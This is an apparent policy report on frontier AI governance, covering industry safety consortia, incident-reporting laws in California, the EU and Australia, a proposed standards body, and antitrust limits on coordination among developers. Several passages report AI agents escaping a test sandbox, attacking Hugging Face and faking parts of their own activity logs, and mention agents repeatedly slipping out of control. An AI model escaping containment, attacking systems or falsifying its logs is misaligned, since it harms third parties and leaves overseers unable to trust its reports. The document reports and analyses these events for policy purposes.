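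The Forum also pays for outside research. Its founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that the Forum now manages. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with virology experiments. Regulators, academic researchers and companies' safety teams can use the test.

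These activities help outsiders do their own work but don't give them access to the findings that members exchange. Universities and civil society groups therefore cannot check whether the published guidance reflects what the companies have learned privately. There are good reasons not to give every university a collection of working jailbreaks. But in its own advice on biological safety tests, the Forum recommends that companies publish some results, keep others private, and share a third group only with trusted networks of experts. A few independent researchers could presumably join such a network for jailbreaks too.

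The case for leaving out other developers is weaker. They run models that attackers can misuse, and they can fix flaws members tell them about. If the six members improve their safeguards while other companies do not, attackers can switch to a less protected model.

The Forum seems to accept this. In February 2026 it said it intended to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to build secure channels with governments where needed. In May it said it was working to include other frontier companies and exploring what it could share with governments. Meserole told Congress in June that many developers already have their own voluntary channels with the US government, so officials do not depend on the Forum for information.

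The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have widened the agreement yet. Its list of publications and news, whose newest entry dates from 31 July 2026, shows no new members after Amazon and Meta and no outside company or government joining the exchange. The November jailbreak announcement doesn't mention any either. The Forum could be running a trial without publicising it. But for a non-member such as xAI, which develops the Grok models, the only publicly described way in is still full membership, with its safety conditions and three-year financial commitment.

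## The case for binding rules

The Frontier Model Forum can invite a developer to join, but a company that stays out owes its members nothing. Supporters of binding rules argue that this weakness extends to members, because a voluntary body cannot make a reluctant company disclose a flaw, pay for shared work or change its plans. They say the companies that most need pressure are probably the least likely to accept it by choice, so the duties have to come from a law or from an industry body that can punish companies that break its rules.

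California relied on this argument in 2025, when its legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), the first American law on frontier AI safety. In the bill's findings, lawmakers credited the major developers with publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent and incomplete to protect the public.

Companies can also take back promises they made voluntarily. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a Future of Life Institute safety index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. All four companies, or their parents, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has published no penalty for members that go back on their promises.

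A company that invites outside investigators can still limit what they examine. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to the news site Mission Local, the investigators could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A regulator with legal powers would not need the company's permission to ask about either.

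### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known industry plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He asked the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. Industry would pay most of the cost, because testing needs expensive staff and computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

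The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. Any model that met the thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of where it came from or whether its developer released it openly. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and possibly for signs of deception. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass.

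Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would largely solve the problem of reluctant companies, because any company that refused to take part would lose the American market. But Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the assessment was reliable enough, or who would keep failed models off the market. A private body could hardly block a model's deployment without a law behind it.

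Hassabis wanted the watchdog he proposed to start work before the end of the year, he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both men wanted mandatory tests, but Amodei would have skipped the voluntary stage in Hassabis's plan.

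### The planned Standards Authority

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, as 李 reports. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for which 李 lists four main tasks:

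- Support tests of models by third parties before release.
- Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made.
- Set up a system for accrediting independent auditors.

The third task most directly addresses the complaint about broken promises, because a company can quietly weaken a promise to pause at a dangerous capability level if nobody has written down what that level is.

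The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that NIST's centre already does some of this testing, but that people in the industry doubt it has enough money and expertise to test increasingly complex models. The Authority's tests could add to the centre's or duplicate them.

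The Authority's reach was also unsettled. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be assessed in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Unless he changes his mind, the Authority will probably begin with the companies most willing to take part.

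The group had considered several well-known people to lead it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and had reportedly approached two former White House officials. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the effort and told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution.

The three companies do not appear to have launched the Authority by early December 2026, though they are still within their own target.

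The Trump administration has made a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form internal teams and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

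The accord includes Meta, which may be outside the Authority's reach, but CNA's account mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. The accord's timing is also awkward for the Authority, because the companies will probably choose their auditors before the Authority can accredit any.

### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

FINRA, the brokers' regulator the plan is modeled on, is a private non-profit that its members fund through fees. It makes and enforces rules, licenses people who work in the securities business, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

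Securities law gives FINRA its power by making membership all but compulsory. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from members. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that refuses or breaks another rule, and it can bar individuals from working for any member. Expulsion is a serious threat because a firm that leaves, even by resigning in protest, usually has to stop trading for the public.

FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and must approve most of them before they take effect. It also inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from firms and people FINRA has punished. This oversight gives the public some protection against a self-regulator that goes easy on its members, and small firms some protection against rules that suit their larger rivals.

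As planned so far, the Authority would take on several of FINRA's tasks but almost none of its powers. It would accredit auditors much as FINRA licenses brokers, and the industry would presumably fund both bodies. But no law would require developers to join, and no public regulator would approve the Authority's rules or hear appeals. Stan reports that the Authority's enforcement powers are not yet defined.

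Members could agree by contract to pay fines, but a company facing a large one might prefer to leave, and it could still sell its models. Expulsion would hurt more if large customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with developers outside the Authority. FINRA had that kind of influence from the start because Congress had already made membership a condition of doing business.

### Reporting duties in law

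Lawmakers have concentrated on a narrower duty, incident reporting. The European Union and California already have such laws, and Australia plans one.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia; exact definition undecided |
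| What | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical safety incidents: certain cases of death, injury, catastrophic harm or deception by a model | Incidents, including misaligned behaviour; exact definition undecided |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The Australian government |
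| How fast | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Rapidly"; no deadline yet |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | "Significant" financial penalties; amount undecided |

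The European rules combine a law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. A company that signs the code promises a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act, whereas a consortium cannot bind a company that rejects its guidelines.

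California's SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a person is hurt or killed as a result; the developer loses control of a model with the same result; or a catastrophic risk comes about. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

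Under SB 53, all developers above the computing threshold must report, but according to the law firm O'Melveny, the $1 million penalty applies to large developers, which the law defines as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A dangerous model falls outside the reporting duty if its developer trained it with less computing power than the threshold.

The law did not cover the most prominent incident of its first year. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August 2026 that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED, this was because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

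The text of the law supports the second reason less clearly. It excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and METR later reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The incident was therefore arguably closer to the threshold than Snow suggested, though the state would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

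OpenAI itself then asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. In November, the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Officials can use general laws on nuisance and business practices to punish a company after an incident, but these laws do not give them early notice of one.

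SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose some information before anything goes wrong. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. They must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and avoid false or misleading statements about their compliance.

The framework has to describe the developer's approach to national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This gives a consortium's guidelines some legal weight. A company can still reject a guideline, but it has to follow any that its framework adopts. Illinois has gone further with the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

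Australia's plan responds to a late warning from OpenAI, which took about three months, from June to September 2026, to tell the government that an OpenAI agent had got into the health website, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. A legal deadline would directly address such delays. The government also wants reports of "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. That could include many events in which nobody is hurt, so Australia's reporting duty may be much broader than California's.

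### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum objects to reporting duties in cases where taking part in a forum can itself expose a company to them. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum writes that companies then "will rationally limit what they share". As a result, other members miss a warning about a flaw that may also affect their models, and the regulator does not learn about it either.

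The Forum also worries that broad definitions could bury serious cases under many minor reports, and that short deadlines could force a company to explain an incident before it understands the cause. California's law partly addresses the second problem by letting a developer amend its report later.

Whether the main objection holds depends on what triggers the duty to report. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The developer must report it whether or not it tells the Forum, so keeping quiet among its peers brings no legal exemption. Its lawyers may still worry that a message to five rivals would prove when it discovered the incident.

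The companies that receive a warning may have more to fear. If they checked their own models and found the same problem, they might have to report it, so their legal departments could prefer not to receive the warning at all.

But most of what Forum members say they exchange, such as collections of jailbreaks, would not count as an incident under California's law or the EU's, because a known weakness has not yet hurt anyone. The objection is therefore fairly weak against these two laws, though it would be stronger against an Australian law that covered all misaligned behaviour. The Forum's brief also gives no example of a company that held back a finding because of a reporting duty.

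The California lawsuit does show why companies might be afraid to disclose safety failures. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the state's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own account that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, so the company may have had little choice about what it disclosed. Even so, other developers' lawyers will have noticed that the state used OpenAI's own figures against it.

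California adopted the kind of narrow definition the Forum prefers, so its officials had no right to a report on agents that attacked another company.

### Protecting what companies report

Lawmakers could instead keep the reporting duty broad and limit what officials may do with the reports. A confidentiality rule would keep competitors and the public from reading a report, and a limit on use would keep a regulator from basing a penalty on it. A company that fears a lawsuit mainly needs the limit on use.

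SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised and combined information in its yearly report, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text on Counsel Stack. But the law does not stop the attorney general, who enforces it, from using a report against the company that filed it. The EU AI Act also requires authorities to protect confidential information, but it has no general ban on using an incident report to penalise the provider.

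Limits on how safety reports can be used are easier to find in older fields. Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules bar it from using those reports to punish the people who file them, unless a report concerns an accident or a crime.

That system is voluntary, but a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure combines similar protection with mandatory reporting. The law directs the federal cybersecurity agency to require reports of major attacks within 72 hours. With some exceptions, it bars governments from using information obtained solely from such a report to take enforcement action against the company, and it prevents the report itself from being used as evidence in court. Congress did not write the law for flaws in AI models, but it shows that a legislature can require companies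 to report and still give them some protection.

Australia may do something similar for AI. It already has "limited use" protections for companies that disclose cyber incidents. According to Piper Alderman, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding them to cover what a frontier AI company voluntarily tells the government about unauthorised activity. The government has accepted a similar recommendation from the review of the OpenAI incident but has not yet made it part of the planned duties. The committee's wording could also exclude reports that the law requires, since those are not voluntary.

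If the rules limit how regulators can use a company's reports against it, a careless company could report its own misconduct mainly to protect itself. The usual solution is to let regulators punish the conduct if they can prove it with other evidence. That works reasonably well in aviation, where radar and air traffic controllers also record what a pilot did. It may work less well in AI, where the developer often holds the only logs, so limiting the use of its reports could give it something close to immunity.

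Employees may also provide evidence. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who report dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority. To be protected, the employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. An investigator who learned of an incident this way would not have to rely on the company's report.

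## The case against coordination among competitors, and what antitrust law allows

A developer that agrees with its rivals to delay a model might break antitrust law, while one that delays a model because a law requires it does not. Some critics of consortia want to keep that difference, arguing that competitors who write safety rules together can use them to slow down and keep newcomers out, and can choose the standard that others will judge them by.

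Suppose three leading developers agree to withhold any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test until an outside auditor approves it. Customers would probably get a safer product, but they would get it later and for the same monthly fee. Each developer could also spend less on research, because it would no longer fear that another would overtake it during the wait. Large customers might then demand the same audit from developers that had no say in designing it. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market.

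Developers of open models probably have the most to lose. They publish a model's weights, so anyone can run it on their own computers. A rule that developers must monitor users, or be able to withdraw a faulty model, would effectively ban open release even of a fairly safe model. A company that sells access only through its own service could easily comply with the same rule.

Members could also write a guideline that is too weak. California's SB 53 gives industry guidelines some legal weight, so a weak one could help a careless company defend its conduct.

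Some of the companies also own stakes in others. AI Central notes that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Even without any agreement, an investor in a leading developer has some reason to prefer rules that protect that developer's position.

### Who opposes coordination

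Mark Zuckerberg objects to industry-wide coordination and wants neither public nor private bodies to govern AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when he spoke, called safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, according to ETV Bharat. He worried that regulation would slow innovation. A slowdown would probably also hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Cohere competes with those companies, but it is also the kind of business their rules could shut out.

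Critics outside the industry have attacked the request for an exemption more than the idea of safety talks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but also proposes a way to structure the talks. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous AI products.

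Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, is also sceptical. Speaking for himself and not the FTC, he said in September 2026 that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought regulation would create barriers to entry and an exemption would make matters worse.

There is little sign so far that safety cooperation has reduced competition. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson himself had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" a month earlier and pointed to almost weekly releases. The critics' case is therefore mostly about what companies might do if they had more freedom to coordinate.

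### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the two main tests courts use to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

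Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, a court will usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, and the choice of test often decides the case.

A concern for safety does not guarantee the more lenient test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would probably have a stronger defence if they argued that their agreement improves the product for customers, rather than that the race between them is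 too dangerous.

The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general, customers and competitors can also sue. Customers and competitors bring most antitrust cases and can normally recover three times their losses. A company that persuades federal officials its plan is harmless can therefore still be sued.

### Protections that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards bodies. Those that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times that amount. The law does not protect members that agree to restrict the marketing or distribution of their products, or that exchange price and sales information not needed for the research. For standards work, it protects the standards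 body but not the companies on its committees.

In their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal analysis on Mondaq calls the statement a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but warns that it does not settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

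The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by changing the law itself. It exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another prevent, investigate or reduce a cybersecurity threat.

This exemption is temporary. Congress originally passed the act for ten years and has extended it until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech.

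Companies could also consult the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when the agencies withdrew them. The agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if it fell within a "safety zone". One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research ventures that faced at least three independent rival efforts. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the leading AI developers much, but the guidelines also explained how officials would analyse collaborations outside the zones.

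The agencies withdrew the guidelines at the end of the Biden administration, a move that Ferguson said left "millions of businesses in the dark". They opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued no replacement by July, according to AI Central. In March Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the government wanted to make its guidance clearer (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). His successor, Stanley Woodward, said in September that the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI.

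### Four cases, from a shared jailbreak to a slowdown

#### Sharing a jailbreak

A company takes the least antitrust risk when it warns its rivals about a jailbreak. The warning doesn't restrict what anyone sells or charges, and it resembles the technical exchanges that the 2014 statement describes. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

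The 2015 exemption concerns threats to computer systems and the information on them, so it would not cover every jailbreak. A jailbreak that exposes a company's data fits well. One that gets a model to explain how to make a biological virus more dangerous fits less clearly, because the threat is to people rather than computer systems. Competitors could probably still lawfully share information about it under the rule of reason.

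Companies are more likely to get into trouble over what they say alongside a safety warning than over the warning itself. An engineer might mention that the flaw affects a model the company plans to release in March. Release dates are commercially sensitive, and rivals could use them to avoid competing directly. The Frontier Model Forum's narrow scope should help its members avoid such slips.

When a reporter asked Assefi in April 2026 about the sharing of information on copied models, he declined to judge it but said his division monitors such activity, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

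#### Agreeing on a test

If developers design a safety test together, the 1993 act probably gives them some protection, because its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover shared red-teaming methods and benchmarks. The companies should sign a contract, because the act applies the rule of reason to people who make or carry out "a contract" for a joint venture.

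Developers can also test one another's models without agreeing on a common test. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own evaluations on the other's public models. Felstead sees the limit to public models as a possible weakness, since deeper cooperation could help developers find problems before release. But access to an unreleased model might reveal a competitor's plans.

Antitrust risk rises if a test favours the companies that wrote it. A test designed for models that run on their developers' own servers, for example, might give an open model a low score for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing the method, letting outsiders challenge it, and leaving each company free to decide what to do with the results. Hidden patents are a separate problem in standards work.

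#### Agreeing on a release threshold

The law is much less certain when companies agree on what they must do in response to a test result. Dario Amodei has suggested common checkpoints, under which a model with a particular dangerous ability must meet agreed alignment requirements before its developer can train it further or release it. The 1993 act probably would not protect such an agreement, because the agreement would restrict how members distribute their products.

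A court could view the threshold as a product standard, like a rule that electrical appliances must pass a fire test, and apply the rule of reason. Or it could view the threshold as a promise between competitors not to sell, and condemn it outright. The companies would have a better case if an independent body set the threshold, the test left little room for discretion, and each developer could still release a model that failed. That last condition would make the agreement easier to defend in court but much weaker as a safety measure. The planned Standards Authority will face the same problem if it sets thresholds without a law behind it.

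#### Agreeing to slow development

An agreement to slow development is the riskiest of the four, because it looks most like a restriction of output. Felstead assesses four designs for a pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

| Design | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
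| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to notify one another of failed tests and pause some of their work | Considerable; a court may treat it as illegal in itself |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses if its own or another developer's model fails | Uncertain; an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason |
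| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation requires developers to pause | None for developers that comply |

The wording of an agreement also matters. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Either could delay a model by three months, but only under the first do the companies agree to delay.

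Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, made this a practical question. It proposes three steps. In the first, developers would give independent evaluators continuing access to their internal systems, which each company can do alone. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on development, possibly including limits on the computing power used for training. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. The third step would extend coordination to non-democratic governments.

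### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the companies agreed to slow development and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions.

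The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place on the day of the essay, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several leading developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

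The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. Their argument is close to the reasoning in the engineers' case.

On the public evidence, the suit looks fairly weak. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as a conspiracy without further evidence of one. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", while Hassabis said the details still needed work. Altman made a firmer commitment to give independent evaluators access, but he did not commit to slowing down by a certain amount. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found private messages in which the companies agreed on dates or limits. OpenAI has said it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

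The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. But defending even a weak lawsuit costs money and may force a company to hand over internal documents. The suit also shows that the risk doesn't come only from federal officials.

### Whether developers need a safe harbour

The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also saw no need for a waiver to cover its talks with Anthropic and Google.

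The Justice Department offered to discuss the problem. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Woodward said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", but that nobody had asked for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. They wanted a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which goes well beyond permission for certain conversations.

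Felstead makes several proposals for reducing the uncertainty:

- **Amend the 1993 act.** Congress could allow a pause in development if the companies link it to a specific risk and agree on it through a transparent process that is limited in time and open to review.
- **Copy the cybersecurity exemption.** A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would protect the exchange of information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. Under the institute's plan, the agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.
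- **Issue new guidelines.** The agencies could create a safe harbour for joint safety research, or at least promise to judge it under the rule of reason.
- **Use business review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can say that it does not intend to, say that it will, or decline to answer.

Only the first two would change the law. A court may find guidelines and review letters persuasive, but they don't bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration can take a different view. Legislation would give companies more certainty, though Felstead sees deadlock in Congress as a real barrier.

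Opponents of an exemption can cite Felstead too, since he thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the business lobby's question in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber published the answers without names and does not say how many people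 replied, so they are useful for their arguments but a poor measure of opinion in the field.

The case for a broad exemption is weak for sharing jailbreaks and tests, because that is probably lawful already and guidance could resolve most of the remaining doubt. The case is stronger for a coordinated slowdown, which companies probably cannot agree on safely under current law. But an exemption could also do the most damage there, since the same agreement could protect both the public from a dangerous model and the leading companies from competition. Felstead's conditions would help, but much depends on who decides that a risk is serious enough to justify a pause. Leaving the decision to the companies would let them choose when to stop competing. If a regulator decides, the government could require the pause, and developers would not need an exemption to comply.

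### Does legal fear really prevent sharing?

The companies' behaviour gives mixed evidence on how much antitrust uncertainty limits cooperation. Anthropic told the US government in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether developers could collaborate on safety standards. Uncertainty about those rules later limited what companies shared about copied models. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its agreement.

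It is also unclear what it means that nobody had requested a meeting by the time Woodward spoke. If antitrust were the main obstacle, we might expect companies to have accepted quickly, but Amodei's essay was only five days old. Felstead suggests that developers may avoid asking for a formal review because the department could decline to state its intentions, which would leave them more uncertain and more worried about an investigation.

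A formal request to the Justice Department would nevertheless be the best test of whether antitrust fear limits sharing. Several developers could ask the department to review a specific exchange, such as monthly sharing of jailbreaks within a week of discovery. If the department approved it and the companies then shared much more, antitrust fear was probably holding them back. If they shared about as much as before, they more likely did not want to help their rivals. The test would require figures from before and after the decision, which the Forum does not publish.

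If Congress lets the 2015 act lapse, that would provide a rougher comparison. If companies then shared far less cyber threat information, it would suggest that the exemption matters, although the act also protects them from other kinds of liability.

Developers could also record every exchange that their lawyers blocked and give the general reason to a trusted outsider. The reason might be antitrust law, but it might also be trade secrets, lawsuits over unsafe products or action by regulators. An antitrust exemption would not remove companies' fear of regulatory action. In November 2026 a White House task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months because its members thought this fear might discourage companies from sharing important information, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

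## Do large memberships write useful guidelines?

Even where antitrust law lets competitors write safety guidelines together, the guidelines may be too vague or too late to matter. A useful guideline is specific enough that an outsider can tell when a company has not followed it. Outsiders could tell if a company ignored an instruction to run 500 named prompts and publish the share of harmful answers, but they would struggle to tell whether it had followed "test the model thoroughly before release". A useful guideline must also be available while developers are still making the decisions it covers, and it must change what they do, since describing what every member already does has no effect on safety.

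### How a standards committee reaches agreement

NIST can settle disputes between members of its consortium, but most formal standards bodies work by consensus. This means broad agreement after a committee has considered every objection, though it doesn't require unanimity. The method started in engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century, according to the historians Yates and Murphy. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a standard normally goes through five stages:

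1. Someone proposes a standard, usually a national standards body. The committee's national members vote for about 12 weeks on whether to start, and several of them must promise to send experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft. This can easily take a year or more.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft for 8 to 16 weeks. The experts answer each comment and may have to circulate another version.
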